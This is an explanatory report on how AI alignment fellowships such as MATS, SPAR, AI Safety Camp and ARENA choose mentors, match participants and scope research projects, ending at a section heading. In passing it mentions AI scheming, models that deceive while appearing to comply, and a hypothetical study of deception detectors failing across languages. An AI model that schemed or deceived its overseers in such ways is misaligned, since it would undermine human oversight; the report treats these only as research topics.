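# How AI alignment fellowships assign and scope participants' research projects

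## What are these programs, and what does it mean to assign and scope a project?

AI alignment is the study of how to make AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend. It is part of AI safety, which also covers other ways advanced AI could do large-scale harm. Alignment fellowships are short programs that bring newcomers into this work by having each of them carry out a research project under someone more experienced. The projects last from one week to several months. Established programs include MATS, SPAR, AI Safety Camp and ARENA.

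People move between the four programs, and a trainee in one can write the questions for another's trainees the next year. ARENA lists MATS scholars among its alumni, SPAR looks for mentors with the research experience of a late PhD student or a MATS scholar, and AI Safety Camp accepts a finished MATS fellowship as enough experience to lead a project.

### The four programs

MATS is the most intensive of these programs. The nonprofit MATS Research runs it to relieve what MATS describes as a shortage of talent in alignment and security research. Participants, whom MATS calls fellows (formerly scholars), work full time from Berkeley or London. They receive housing, meals, travel and a stipend ($5,000 a month for autumn 2026). Applicants don't need prior experience in AI safety. They apply first to a track, which is a broad research area, and then to streams within it. A stream consists of one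 mentor, or a group of mentors with a shared research agenda, and the fellows they take on. The summer 2026 cohort was the largest so far, with 120 fellows and 100 mentors by MATS's count. After the main phase, fellows can apply for an extension phase of 6 to 12 more months of funded work. Roughly 80% of those who applied in recent cohorts were accepted, according to MATS's *Autumn 2026*.

SPAR, the Supervised Program for Alignment Research, is a larger program that is remote and part-time. Its participants, called mentees, include undergraduates and working professionals. They gain research experience by helping mentors with research the mentors already want done. Kairos, a nonprofit that trains people for AI safety and policy work, runs SPAR twice a year. In a job advertisement, *Head of SPAR*, Kairos reported that each cohort has more than 400 mentees and 130 mentors, drawn from over 2,000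 applicants. An earlier listing, SPAR's *Mentor*, described SPAR as a volunteer program, but Kairos now says it is considering stipends, among other changes.

AI Safety Camp differs in purpose from the other programs. It exists to start unusual projects as well as to train people, and its organizers call it "part incubator and part talent funnel" in their funding appeal. Anyone with an idea and some research experience can apply to be a project lead (called a "research lead" in earlier editions), who proposes a project and runs its team. The others on the project are team members. The camp is online and had no money for stipends when it recruited leads for its eleventh edition. It also accepts work that might not count as research at the other three programs, including campaigns to stop or pause AI development and, in the eleventh edition, a YouTube channel of short videos.

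ARENA, the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator, is a four- or five-week course in London that teaches about 30 people the engineering skills needed for safety research: training neural networks, examining their internals, and building tests of what models can do. Participants spend the last week on a capstone, a short project that builds on the course. ARENA pays for travel, housing and food but gives no stipend.

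Team sizes are harder to establish than dates. Kairos reported 80 projects and 309 mentees for SPAR's Fall 2025 round, or just under four mentees per project. Manifund's *11th edition of AI Safety Camp*, the organizers' request for donations, described plans for 150 or more people and 40 projects, also about four people per project. A later third-party listing, Applied Adversarial Epistemics Tracker's *AI Safety Camp 11 (Virtual Edition 2026)*, gave a total of 27 projects and an expected commitment of 10 hours a week for everyone on a team.

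| | MATS | SPAR | AI Safety Camp | ARENA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohort | Autumn 2026: September 28 to December 4. Next: January 19 to April 10, 2027 | Spring 2026: February 16 to May 16 | Edition 11: January 10 to late April 2026 | ARENA 9.0: October 5 to November 6, 2026 |
| Time for the project | 10 weeks (12 in the next cohort) | 3 months | 14 weeks | 1 week |
| Weekly hours | 40 | 5–20 | About 10; at least 10 for leads | Full-time course |
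| People on a project | One fellow, sometimes with others from the stream | About four mentees (Fall 2025 average) | A lead and a chosen team, about four people in the organizers' plan | About 30 on the whole course |
| Supervision | Mentor, at least 1 hour a week, plus a research manager | Mentor, 2–10 hours a week | Project lead, with weekly team meetings | Teaching assistants |

The research manager in the MATS column is a staff member who meets most fellows and mentors weekly and helps them plan and get unstuck. None of the other three programs advertises an equivalent, though Kairos is considering hiring research managers for SPAR.

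Nearly all of these figures, and most of the evidence on how projects turn out, come from the programs themselves. That evidence appears mainly in retrospectives, the reports that programs publish on their finished cohorts.

### Assigning a project takes several decisions

Assigning a project means deciding which participant works on which question. Scoping it means deciding what the project will try to answer or build, and what it will leave out, given the hours available. Both involve several decisions, including which research areas and supervisors to admit, who writes the question, who matches participants to it, how large the project should be, who checks the plan, and whether the question can change after work begins.

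The first of these decisions greatly narrows applicants' options before anyone reads their applications. MATS has seven tracks, ranging from empirical research to biosecurity and founding new organizations. SPAR's headings for its roughly 130 Spring 2026 projects included alignment, evaluations and control (about 58 projects), policy and governance (about 45), interpreting neural networks' internals (18) and AI welfare (6), so an applicant interested in AI welfare had only six projects to choose from. The headings add up to more than the total, so some projects must be listed under more than one.

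After that the programs part ways, mostly over whether the person or the question comes first.

At SPAR, a mentor submits a project, SPAR decides whether to accept it, and mentees then apply to that project. The mentor chooses among the applicants and may take nobody. AI Safety Camp follows the same order, with a project lead in place of the mentor. The lead proposes a project, the organizers help improve the plan and judge the improved version, and team members apply only after that.

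MATS selects mentors and their research agendas before it selects fellows, and many streams settle the exact research question last. Two mentors who study scheming, in which AI systems pursue hidden aims while appearing to comply, told applicants for autumn 2026 that they would set the high-level direction but that it was "not fully clear what exactly the project will look like" by September. An agent foundations stream in the summer 2026 cohort, working on the theory of when people can justifiably trust an AI system, aimed to settle each topic by the second week. ARENA participants are admitted to the course, work through a fixed curriculum, and in the final week choose a paper to reproduce or a small project of their own.

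If a program chooses the research question before the team, organizers can reject a bad question without affecting any participant, and the supervisor can recruit for the skills the project needs. But the plan then has to be made before anyone has met the participants. A program that chooses people first can fit the question to them, but doing so takes time from the project. For example, spending two weeks finding a topic would use a fifth of a ten-week fellowship.

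Who writes the question is separate from when it is written. In a mentor-proposed project, the supervisor assigns a question or offers a list to pick from, while in a participant-proposed project the question comes from the person who will carry it out. MATS has both kinds. One autumn 2026 stream, on cybersecurity benchmarks, assigns the direction and leaves fellows "significant tactical freedom". A biosecurity mentor in the same cohort lets fellows define their own projects, subject to the mentor's agreement. At AI Safety Camp, the same project can fall into both categories. It is participant-proposed for the lead, who must spend at least ten hours a week on the camp and take an active part in the project, but the other team members join somebody else's question, much as a SPAR mentee does.

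The programs also review projects at different points. The camp does most of its reviewing before the start, when organizers, former leads and a few other trusted people comment on the draft plan. SPAR requires a midterm report and a final one. MATS fellows traditionally submit a research plan about halfway through the main phase. It sets out a threat model (an account of how the harm in question would come about), a theory of change and the planned outputs. By then a fellow has several weeks of results to plan from, but less time to act on criticism.

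The last decision is whether to pivot, which means changing the research question or method after work has begun. Some mentors select fellows who are willing to do this. The selection criteria for a MATS stream on physical defenses against engineered pathogens include being "happy to pivot in response to findings or feedback". At the Alignment Research Center, a small theoretical research group that hosts another stream, most fellows work on more than one project, so the first assignment usually doesn't determine what they do for their whole stay.

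### Two ways to choose badly

Fellowships help assign and scope projects because newcomers can't reliably pick good problems themselves. This ability is called research taste, and it includes judging which questions are worth the time, which can be answered with the available methods, and when to stop or change direction. It is hard to teach in ten weeks, and some mentors plan around that. Arthur Conmy, who supervised a MATS stream on interpretability (the study of what happens inside a neural network) in summer 2026, told applicants that a good sense of the right next step was valuable. But he put more weight on fast execution, because he found it easier to steer a project himself than to teach someone to work quickly. In an arrangement like that, the fellow does most of the work and relies on the mentor's research taste.

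A newcomer without someone else's research judgment to rely on can go wrong in two main ways. One is to choose a question too big to finish. For example, a hypothetical SPAR mentee with three months of evenings sets out to build a detector for deception in language models. She needs a definition that separates deception from ordinary error, some models she knows to be deceptive, the detector itself, and a reason to believe it will work on a model nobody has tried it on. Any of these could take a team longer than she has. When the program ends, she has a long reading list and half a dataset. A scoped version of the project might test whether one published detector, built on English text, still works when the model lies in French. She could finish that by the end of the program, and the result, though modest, would be of some use to people who build detectors.

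The other error is to choose a tractable question with little bearing on safety. Suppose, in another invented example, that a fellow measures whether twelve chatbots do arithmetic better when the question ends in an exclamation mark. The experiment takes a weekend and produces clear graphs, but no developer would train, test or release a model differently because of the results, whatever they were. This mistake is probably harder for the fellow to notice than the first, because the work produces all the usual signs of progress.

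The standard check against it is the theory of change, the chain of steps by which a piece of research is supposed to reduce a risk. The exclamation-mark study has no first step, but for the French test the chain might run as follows. Developers come to rely on detectors to catch deceptive models. A detector that fails in other languages would give false reassurance. Publishing the failure would lead the detector's builders to fix it or trust it less, and fewer deceptive models would get through. Writing out the steps lets a reviewer dispute any of them, for example by arguing that developers may never rely on such detectors.

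SPAR accepts a project only if the mentor can scope it for three months of work at 5 to 20 hours a week per mentee, with a team the mentor can comfortably supervise. The project must also have "a clear theory of change" for mitigating catastrophic risks from advanced AI. One MATS biosecurity mentor lets fellows choose their own projects but keeps a veto to make sure that the choice is "both useful and viable". Such rules show what organizers worry about, but they are weaker evidence of how often newcomers choose projects that are unworkable or not useful.

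ARENA relies heavily on the first check. It strongly encourages participants to reproduce a published paper in their capstone week and will support other projects if they are "well-scoped". With a reproduction, someone has already shown that the question can be answered, so the project is much less likely to be too ambitious. Relevance to safety matters less because the week's stated goal is to develop research and implementation skills.

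The second check, whether a project would reduce a risk, is more contentious because it depends on what one believes about AI. Three months is enough to learn whether a project fits into three months, but its effect on risk may stay unclear for years, and people in the field disagree about which risks are real and what would reduce them. AI Safety Camp asks for less agreement. Its organizers say that every project has a plausible theory of change "under some reasonable assumptions", that these assumptions differ from project to project, and that applicants should judge for themselves. The organizers do seem to want a firmer filter. In the funding request *12th Edition of AI Safety Camp*, Remmelt Ellen, who coordinates the camp's projects on stopping or pausing AI, promised a more rigorous evaluation of research assumptions at the application stage.

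Correcting one of these errors can also cause the other. The easiest way to make a grand question finishable is to narrow it, but each cut risks removing the part that mattered. If the mentee with the French test runs short of time and cuts it to one small model and ten sentences, she will finish, but people who build detectors will learn nothing from the result.

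## How does MATS settle who works on what?

MATS staff rarely choose research projects themselves. They recruit expert advisers, the advisers rate the people who want to be mentors, the accepted mentors choose fellows, and each fellow then agrees on a project with a mentor. MATS calls this a "chain of trust", and staff oversee every step. This process lets the program support research in fields where nobody on the staff is an expert.

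### Choosing the mentors

MATS had no panel of advisers until 2024. For the summer 2023 cohort, its executive team chose mentors from people who had applied through a form. According to the retrospective on that cohort by Rocket, Gil and colleagues, the team considered how much each applicant's research agenda would reduce catastrophic risk from AI and whether it might open up a new approach to the problem. The team also considered the applicant's research and mentoring experience, what they would do without MATS's support, and how supporting them would shape the wider field. By the following winter, it was also considering what trusted experts thought of each applicant.

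MATS had about 60 fellows and estimated that AI safety had about 500 technical researchers, so choosing many mentors who did one kind of research could tilt the whole field toward it. The team therefore treated research agendas as a portfolio of bets, some of which might fail. On that view, a mentor's value depends on who else is in the cohort, and a fifth good mentor in one area usually adds less than the first.

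Limited funding also restricted the number of places for fellows. The team assigned places where one more fellow would do the most good, up to the number each mentor was willing to take. An experienced mentor might get four fellows before a new mentor got one, but a new mentor's first fellow could be more valuable than an experienced mentor's eighth.

For Winter 2024-25, 87 people applied to mentor. Together they wanted about 223 fellows, but MATS expected to take 80. By then MATS had an advisory panel. Staff had listed about 100 possible advisers and invited about 30, of whom 12 were available. The 12 came from AI safety nonprofits, the safety teams of large AI companies, policy think tanks and grantmakers.

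Most advisers concentrated on applicants in their own fields. For each applicant, they could give a score from 1 to 10, suggest a minimum and an ideal number of fellows, state their confidence, and declare a conflict of interest. The median applicant got four ratings, and all but one got at least three. As a rule of thumb, MATS accepted everyone who averaged 7 or more, then picked some of those between 5 and 7 to widen the range of research. In neglected areas, staff paid special attention to specialists' scores.

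The middle band was meant partly to correct for bias in the panel, a reasonable worry with only 12 people. Six of them worked on control (keeping an AI system from doing harm even if it tries to) or red-teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses). Only three worked on agent foundations (the mathematical theory of agents and their goals), cooperation between AI systems, or how systems could learn human values. Those three fields shared a track with 15 mentor applicants, so a few specialists' opinions could count for a lot there.

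Staff then decided how many fellows each mentor would get, using the advisers' scores and recommendations and, for returning mentors, ratings from past fellows and from research managers. After that, MATS made an exception for one late applicant because they were very prominent in the field. Some mentors took fewer fellows than MATS had offered, so staff passed the spare places to other mentors and to people on the waiting list. The cohort ended up with 77 fellows, three short of the 80 places available, despite requests for 223.

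The number of would-be mentors kept growing, to 115 for the next cohort, according to MATS's *Summer 2025*.

MATS published its account of this process so that funders and collaborators could trust the results. One reader objected that knowing how many advisers had worked at a large AI company, or were interested in AI control, didn't show whether their judgment was any good, and asked for their names. MATS answered that it had promised the advisers confidentiality and that anonymity made their ratings franker, as in journal peer review. The reader replied that anonymous peer review is a fairly recent invention with a poor record.

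MATS later named ten of the 12 advisers, along with five more who had joined for summer 2025. Two of the five, Caspar Oesterheld and Jesse Clifton, work on cooperation between AI systems, an area where the first panel had little expertise.

Some of the named advisers are also MATS mentors, including Neel Nanda, who runs the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, and Buck Shlegeris and Ethan Perez, who have both pitched projects to fellows. MATS disregarded advisers' ratings of themselves, but that does little to correct for an adviser's sincere belief that his own kind of research is best. Averaging several ratings dilutes one adviser's preference, but not a preference that most of the panel shares.

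### Why mentors come before fellows

MATS has given two reasons for choosing mentors before fellows. The main one is that it considers mentors the best judges of who can contribute to their projects. The other is that the number of fellows it can support depends on its funding, and funders base their decisions partly on the mentors.

Mentors' time is also limited. When MATS surveyed its mentors in Winter 2023-24, 95% said that taking one more fellow would reduce progress on their own work. If MATS admitted fellows first, some might find no mentor willing to supervise them. Rocket and colleagues reported that one mentor in summer 2023 took no fellows because no application met that mentor's standard. MATS would rather turn away a strong applicant than admit a weak one, since a weak fellow takes up a mentor's time.

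The drawback is that a topic without a mentor normally gets no fellows, however many applicants care about it. Mentors take part partly to get help with their research, so the projects they offer will tend to be the next pieces of their own agendas. They seem to get less help than they hope for. In Winter 2023-24, far fewer mentors reported that the program had advanced their agenda than had expected it to. MATS thought first-time mentors had overestimated what could be done in ten weeks.

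### The dispute over topics

Because MATS picks the mentors, it's largely responsible for what its fellows study. In Winter 2023-24, 44% of fellows' research was on interpretability, 18% on evaluations and demonstrations of what models can do, and 17% on oversight and control. For summer 2024, MATS planned to cut interpretability to 35%, raise oversight and control to 27%, and have evaluations and demonstrations at 17%.

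One mentor, Nanda, had a large effect on the winter figure because he supervised 10 of the 63 fellows. He argued that people should judge the mix by counting fellows, because the number per mentor varies so much.

In an online discussion before the summer program, a commenter who worked in AI policy argued for a much bigger change. MATS had asked fellows which organizations they wanted to meet at a career fair, and the top three were Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. MATS could explain this by saying that the leading teams in its fellows' research areas were at the big companies, but the commenter considered that explanation circular because MATS had chosen both the mentors and the fellows. The commenter also thought that AI companies could already attract and pay good technical people far more easily than governments could. They pointed to the ERA fellowship as a better model, where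 two thirds of the fellows were going to work on governance, including technical governance.

Ryan Kidd, MATS's co-executive director, replied that MATS had been trying to recruit governance mentors. It had approached seven governance and strategy researchers for summer 2023, and one was interested. It tried again for the winter, with little success. For the two cohorts after that, it approached 25 people, who told others, and seven more researchers expressed interest. Summer 2024 would have four governance mentors. Kidd added that money wasn't the constraint for that summer, and that MATS would expand governance further if more good mentors came forward. He suspected that other fellowships had already recruited many of the suitable people, and that some governance researchers didn't want to associate with a program closely tied to alignment and to Berkeley's AI risk community. He also argued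 that some of MATS's technical work, such as measuring dangerous capabilities, helps policymakers indirectly.

Nanda defended the fellows' career preferences. He thought the companies' alignment teams did useful work, that some of it required direct access to the most advanced models, and that these teams were good places for junior researchers to learn engineering. It seemed reasonable to him that fellows who had specialized in interpretability wanted to join such a team. He acknowledged that he was biased because he worked at Google DeepMind.

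Nanda's argument would hold even if MATS had plenty of governance mentors to choose from, but Kidd's depends on those mentors being scarce. The figures MATS published for Winter 2024-25 make it possible to check whether they were still scarce then.

| Track, Winter 2024-25 | Applied to mentor | Accepted as mentors | Fellows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight and control | 18 (21%) | 11 (29%) | 24 (31%) |
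| Interpretability | 24 (28%) | 7 (18%) | 18 (23%) |
| Evaluations | 14 (16%) | 8 (21%) | 17 (22%) |
| Agency (including agent foundations) | 15 (17%) | 6 (16%) | 10 (13%) |
| Governance and strategy | 15 (17%) | 6 (16%) | 8 (10%) |

Fifteen people applied to mentor in governance and strategy, and MATS accepted six. Those six had eight fellows between them, while seven interpretability mentors had 18. A shortage of willing governance researchers can therefore no longer fully explain the field's small share of fellows. Perhaps the advisers gave the other nine applicants low scores, or the six accepted mentors didn't want more fellows. The published totals don't show which. Most of the drop in governance's share came when staff allocated places, since governance had 16% of the mentors but only 10% of the fellows.

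Interpretability's share shrank by more than MATS had planned for summer 2024. The comparison is rough, because the 44% figure is based on the fellows' research and the 23% figure on their mentors. But misclassification would have to be extensive to produce a gap that size.

The Winter 2024-25 breakdown seems to be the latest that counts fellows by topic. MATS has since expanded from five tracks to seven, and policy and governance now has a track separate from strategy and forecasting. This makes governance more visible in the program, but the list of tracks doesn't show what share of fellows work on it.

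### Matching fellows to mentors

For years each stream reviewed its own applications. Summer 2026 was the first cohort with a central review, according to MATS (2026), an unsigned analysis of the selection process over five cohorts. About 2,200 people applied. A language model screened out applicants clearly below a minimum standard, and further automated grading scored the rest on research skill, technical skill and soft skills. The 1,059 who got through then applied to particular streams and ranked them. The mentors in each stream still reviewed and ranked their own applicants, which MATS thinks is the decision they make best.

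The results were decent for applicants. MATS's *Stream–applicant matching*, also unsigned, covers the 108 people who accepted an offer. Of these, 40 joined their first-choice stream and 66 joined one of their top three. Excluding the 18 people with no ranking on record, those shares are 44% and 73%. The other 24 joined a stream they had ranked fourth or lower, so the mentors' preferences probably shaped their research topics more than their own preferences did. The figures leave out anyone who declined an offer, which makes the matching look a little better than it was.

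MATS has kept the same general approach for the cohort starting in January 2027. Applicants to the empirical track first take one or two standard assessments of research taste and technical skill. They then rank streams, and mentors rank applicants, often after interviews and work tests. A final matching process uses both sets of rankings. Most streams ask for short written answers, but some may ask for a longer research proposal. In those streams, an applicant's own idea can help her get in even if she later works on something else.

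It is hard to predict from an application who will do well. MATS found that, across three earlier cohorts, information from applications explained between 8% and 34% of the variation in mentors' later ratings of their fellows. Scores on a general programming test predicted who got in but had almost no relation to those ratings. This is partly to be expected, because only admitted fellows are rated, and if nearly all of them program well, differences in programming won't explain much. Mentors may also learn things from interviews and work tests that aren't in the application. Still, the result suggests that which applicant gets which place depends a good deal on luck.

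MATS applicants have sometimes been able to apply with their own research proposal. MATS's undated *Frequently Asked Questions* page offered this option but warned that it would probably be more selective than applying to a mentor. MATS has also announced a separate Residency of 6 to 24 months, which it describes as support for researchers pursuing an ambitious agenda. Its rationale is that some foundational problems take years of sustained work.

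### How much choice the fellow has

Once a fellow has joined a stream, how much say she has in her project depends mostly on the mentor. When Rocket and colleagues surveyed the summer 2023 cohort, around a quarter of fellows reported "total creative control" over their research direction. Another quarter had picked a project from a list or been assigned one, and the other half were somewhere in between. In Winter 2023-24, MATS asked how much influence mentors had over the choice of project, and the most common answer was that the mentor had "shaped" it. Some mentors had more influence and assigned topics or presented a list.

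The two surveys used different categories, so they can't show whether fellows gained or lost control from one cohort to the next. In both, the usual arrangement was some kind of negotiation. "Total creative control" probably means less than it suggests, because those fellows had applied to work with a particular mentor on a particular agenda and needed that mentor's help. Most of them therefore had good reason to choose a project close to that agenda.

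Fellows can also end up with freedom because their mentor is busy. One Winter 2023-24 fellow, whose mentor knew the project only in outline, thought this was great for intellectual freedom but would have liked the mentor to be more involved. Another fellow felt that the research direction stayed open-ended and that they were mostly on their own.

A mentor can assign the research question and then leave the day-to-day work to the fellow, or let the fellow choose the question and then go through the code with her. In summer 2023, about half of fellows had mentors who discussed the project only at a high level, and the other half had mentors who also discussed implementation details.

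The summer 2026 streams varied widely in how much say fellows had over their research question. Fellows had the least say with the cybersecurity mentors who assign the direction and leave the tactics to fellows. A mentor working on AI control proposed several projects by default, and fellows could choose one or pitch their own. The agent foundations mentor had no list of projects. The mentor planned to go through the current state of their own research with the fellows, find out what interested them, and look for a topic where the two overlapped. That stream aimed to settle each topic by week 2.

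The Alignment Research Center has several possible mentors for each fellow, so it adds a first step, pairing the fellow with the mentor who best suits her skills and interests. MATS told applicants that the two then discuss possible projects and choose one based on the center's research goals and the fellow's preferences.

### The pitch session and the trial week

In the summer 2026 "megastream", fellows started without a project or a settled mentor. A large group of researchers shared one application. The stream covered much of the empirical safety research on language models, including control, oversight, security and model welfare.

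At the start of the program, the AI company Anthropic ran a session where dozens of researchers from Anthropic, Redwood Research, OpenAI and other organizations pitched projects they wanted someone to work on. Fellows could pitch projects too. Fellows then had about a week to try projects out and look for problems that might make them fail. They submitted their preferences and began receiving assignments in week 2. The person who had pitched a project became its primary mentor and the main decision-maker on its key milestones. Other supervisors could join as co-mentors.

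Here the choice of project determines the mentor, which reverses the usual order at MATS. Fellows also learn more by trying projects than they would from a list. A few days of work can reveal that a project that sounded good in a five-minute pitch depends on a dataset that doesn't exist, or on an experiment that costs too much to run. However, nobody can try dozens of projects in a week, so fellows presumably rank most of them by their pitches, which favors researchers who present well. The trial also takes one week of the ten-week program, though the work isn't wasted if the fellow is assigned a project she tried.

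For autumn 2026, MATS renamed this the "Anthropic Stream" and kept the pitch session and trial week. The new description lists only Anthropic mentors and no longer mentions pitches from Redwood Research, OpenAI and other organizations. Fellows may therefore hear a narrower range of ideas, although the list of research areas is unchanged.

The other streams that returned in autumn hardly changed. The cybersecurity mentors still assign the direction, and the Alignment Research Center still pairs each fellow with a mentor first. Most of the new arrangements came with new mentors, several of them in MATS's first biosecurity track.

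Fellows in two biosecurity streams get a short list of projects, then meet with their mentors to discuss which would excite them most or suit them best. One stream works on physical defenses against engineered pathogens. The other builds mathematical models to compare ways of preventing or limiting pandemics, and its mentor is also happy to discuss fellows' own ideas. The biosecurity mentor who lets fellows define their own projects, subject to a veto, also lets them spend the first week exploring several before they pick one. That mentor is strongest in pandemic preparedness, epidemiology and research policy and, according to the description, won't debug code. Letting the fellow scope the project makes sense in that case, because she may well be the better judge of what she can build in ten weeks.

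A theory stream in London gives fellows longer to choose a project. Most of its projects aim to estimate quantities by working through the structure of the problem instead of by random sampling, the usual method. According to MATS, the mentor plans to discuss a few projects with each fellow and allow time to work on each one, and expects fellows to be working almost entirely on a single problem by the third week. It can be very hard to tell from a description of a mathematical problem whether one will make progress on it, so trying several may waste less time than committing to the wrong one.

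### Neel Nanda's sprint

Nanda makes candidates do research before he decides whether to accept them. His selection runs alongside MATS's central process and starts months before the research phase.

The application to work with Nanda is itself a small research project. In *Neel Nanda MATS applications open*, he asked applicants for the cohort that began in January 2026 to spend about 12 hours, and at most 20, on a mechanistic interpretability problem of their choice and send him a write-up of what they had learned. He offered a long list of suggestions, but he judged applicants partly on whether they chose an interesting problem.

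About 32 people then went through a paid, five-week exploration phase online. For the first three weeks they prepared part time by reading papers, going to talks and doing projects lasting a few days with other candidates. They spent the last two weeks on a full-time research sprint in pairs. Admission to the 12-week research phase in Berkeley depended largely on the sprint, and Nanda had room for about eight people. Those who got in worked in pairs to write a paper, and each pair got an hour and a half of his time a week. *Neel Nanda's MATS Summer 2026 Applications Open!* (2025) announced another five-week exploration phase of about the same size for the next cohort, starting in February.

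In Winter 2023-24, Nanda's sprint determined both which fellows he accepted and what they worked on. He took 30 people into his training phase and 10 of them into the research phase, and the accepted pairs continued their sprint projects. They began the main program with two weeks of results, a partner they had already worked with, and a mentor who had seen evidence that the idea was worth pursuing. At that point, fellows in most other streams were still choosing a topic or had one that nobody had tried.

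A two-week sprint probably favors questions that can produce a clear result in that time over questions that need a month of groundwork, even if the slower questions matter more. Nanda can partly correct for this by rewarding a pair for good reasoning on a problem that didn't work out.

The method is also demanding for those who don't get in, about three quarters of the people in the exploration phase. Nanda warned applicants that some people find the competition very stressful and that anyone with a full-time job may struggle to make time. He has tried to make the five weeks worthwhile for everyone. In the summer 2025 cohort, five people who didn't continue with him found other MATS mentors through taking part, and he helped eight to ten turn their sprint projects into papers. Arthur Conmy, a former fellow of Nanda's, told summer 2026 applicants that he would interview people from the sprint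 whom Nanda couldn't take.

Nanda's applicants have more freedom to choose a problem than most people entering MATS, but they choose with him in mind. He told them he would be more excited about applications that matched his interests, and that those interests had changed. He had become fairly pessimistic about completely reverse-engineering neural networks, and preferred work on the broad properties of models or on practical uses of interpretability. An applicant could still propose to reverse-engineer a network, but Nanda would be skeptical.

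He also said that a supervisor can be useful in so little time because research taste is quick to use once learned, though poor feedback makes it slow to learn. If that is right, a short weekly meeting can be enough to steer a pair away from a bad problem, provided they can do the rest of the work without him.

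## How do SPAR and AI Safety Camp choose projects before recruiting participants?

Unlike many MATS streams, SPAR and AI Safety Camp settle the research question before they recruit participants. SPAR looks for mentors with a research record to propose projects, while AI Safety Camp will accept a project lead with about a year of research experience and a good plan.

SPAR can review many proposals because it checks research records, which are fairly quick to verify. AI Safety Camp has a very small staff and judges project plans, which takes longer, especially when the organizers also help improve them.

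The difference shows in these dates, which SPAR set for Spring 2026 and AI Safety Camp set for its eleventh edition. The camp later moved its deadline for team members from November 16 to November 23.

| Step | SPAR, Spring 2026 | AI Safety Camp, edition 11 |
|---|---|---|
| Proposals due | December 5 | September 28 |
| Revised proposals due | None scheduled | October 19 |
| Project list published | December 17 | October 25 |
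| Applications to join close | January 14 | November 23 |
| Supervisors finish choosing | February 6 | December 21 |
| Projects start | February 16 | January 10 |

A SPAR mentor writes a project proposal about ten weeks before work begins, and an AI Safety Camp lead writes one about 15 weeks before. Half of the extra time comes before the project list appears, because the camp gives leads three weeks to revise their proposals. In either program, someone else may publish an answer to the research question before the team first meets.

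### What SPAR asks of mentors

Prospective mentors send SPAR a research proposal in one of its focus areas, which are technical AI safety, policy and governance, strategy, security and, since Spring 2026, biosecurity. In it, they commit to a certain level of involvement. Mentors can share a project or run several if they can give each one the time they promised. SPAR also offers grants of up to $30,000 per project for expenses such as computing.

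The most important criterion in SPAR's 2025 rules for mentors is that the topic must address catastrophic risks from AI. The rules give varied examples, including reviews of risk assessment techniques, proposals for international coordination, replications of safety papers, and a user interface for red-teaming. SPAR evidently doesn't require a new research idea, since a replication or an interface needn't contain one.

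Biosecurity projects don't have to focus on AI, but their theory of change must have some potential to prevent or limit biological attacks that AI makes easier. A project on detecting outbreaks early might qualify, for example, because it would help no matter how the attacker designed the pathogen. SPAR typically turns down laboratory work because the program is remote.

SPAR also limits mentors' choice of topic according to their seniority. Senior graduate students, postdocs, faculty and professionals at AI labs can propose anything within the focus areas. Junior graduate students and MATS fellows have to stay close to their existing research. Anyone else needs credentials that clearly fit the project, and undergraduates are accepted as mentors only in exceptional cases. How rigorous a proposal must be also depends on the mentor's experience, with SPAR presumably expecting more from less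 experienced mentors.

SPAR uses a mentor's past work as evidence that the new project is sound. This makes sense for junior mentors, because someone who has spent a year on interpretability has probably learned which interpretability questions are tractable, but not which policy questions are. The evidence is weaker for a professor, who can propose a project in a part of AI safety she has never worked in.

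Mentors have not yet committed to a project when SPAR accepts their proposal, and they can still cancel it. Some of the projects that applicants see listed may therefore not run.

### How mentees get onto a project

Applicants browse the list and can apply to several projects at once. They answer general questions, then questions written by each mentor. Mentors decide which skills they need, whom to interview and whom to accept. Many review applications as they arrive, so places on a popular project can fill before the deadline.

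According to SPAR's *Advice for applying*, the most popular project in Fall 2025 drew 249 applications and the least popular drew five. SPAR puts a "Fewer applications" badge on less competitive projects to direct people to them, although the badge can attract a surge of applications.

SPAR also encourages people to apply to many projects. In the same round, 13% of those who applied to one or two projects got a place, compared with 20% of those who applied to three to five and 33% of those who applied to six to ten. Applying to more projects does improve a person's chances, because each mentor decides independently. But people who write many careful applications may also be more motivated or better qualified, so the advice probably helps less than these figures suggest.

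Application numbers are poor evidence that applicants act as a second check on projects by avoiding the bad ones. SPAR notes that famous mentors and prestigious organizations usually attract the most applicants, and most mentees are new to research, so they have little else to go on. The project with five applicants could have been excellent. A weak project could also go ahead easily, since its mentor needs only one suitable mentee.

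### Screening more than 130 projects

SPAR began as a program for students, run by groups at UC Berkeley, Georgia Tech and Stanford. Its first wave had 18 projects, most of them in alignment research. The number had grown to 46 by Spring 2025, and SPAR advertised more than 80 for Fall 2025. It listed more than 130 for Spring 2026, which it called the largest round of any AI safety research fellowship so far.

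SPAR says it didn't change its admission bar for mentors between Fall 2025 and Spring 2026, despite its fast growth. The project counts aren't enough to confirm this, because they include only accepted proposals. Accepting 130 projects would be quite selective if 600 people had offered them, but would involve almost no screening if only 150 had.

SPAR has become stricter about mentors over time. At first, it had no application process for them. According to SPAR's *Information on being a mentor*, the organizers would host and promote every proposal by default, and would contact mentors privately if a project didn't meet the guidelines. Mentors had to give at least one hour a week. They now have to apply and offer at least two hours.

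The range of acceptable topics has widened, however. For Spring 2026, SPAR invited any project related to making transformative AI go well, including work on AI welfare (whether AI systems have interests that matter morally) and gradual disempowerment (people slowly losing influence as AI takes over their roles). Biosecurity, the new category, had only 11 projects, so it accounts for a small part of the growth.

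The wider invitation doesn't fit well with SPAR's criteria. On its page for mentors in that round, SPAR still required a clear theory of change for mitigating catastrophic risks, yet it listed six projects on AI welfare and seven on the philosophy of AI. Some of those mentors may have made a convincing case that their work would reduce catastrophic risk, but it seems more likely that SPAR applied the criterion loosely to them.

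SPAR's application dates also suggest how closely it screened projects. Mentor applications opened in November and closed on December 5, and SPAR announced its decisions on December 15. Staff could have started reading in November, but they still had to finish choosing in the last ten days, from a pool that yielded over 130 projects. That is enough time to check each project's topic, proposed hours and mentor's record, but a close review of every research plan would have needed many reviewers.

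SPAR can justify lighter screening by the kind of mentors it accepts. A mentor from Google DeepMind or RAND wants the research done and has a reputation among colleagues to protect, so has reasons not to propose a hopeless project. Those reasons make it more likely that a project is feasible than that it is relevant. A competent researcher can still overestimate how much her specialty reduces catastrophic risk, and SPAR can't detect this from a good publication record. SPAR requires written reports from mentees, but only after the project is under way.

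### From open call to team at AI Safety Camp

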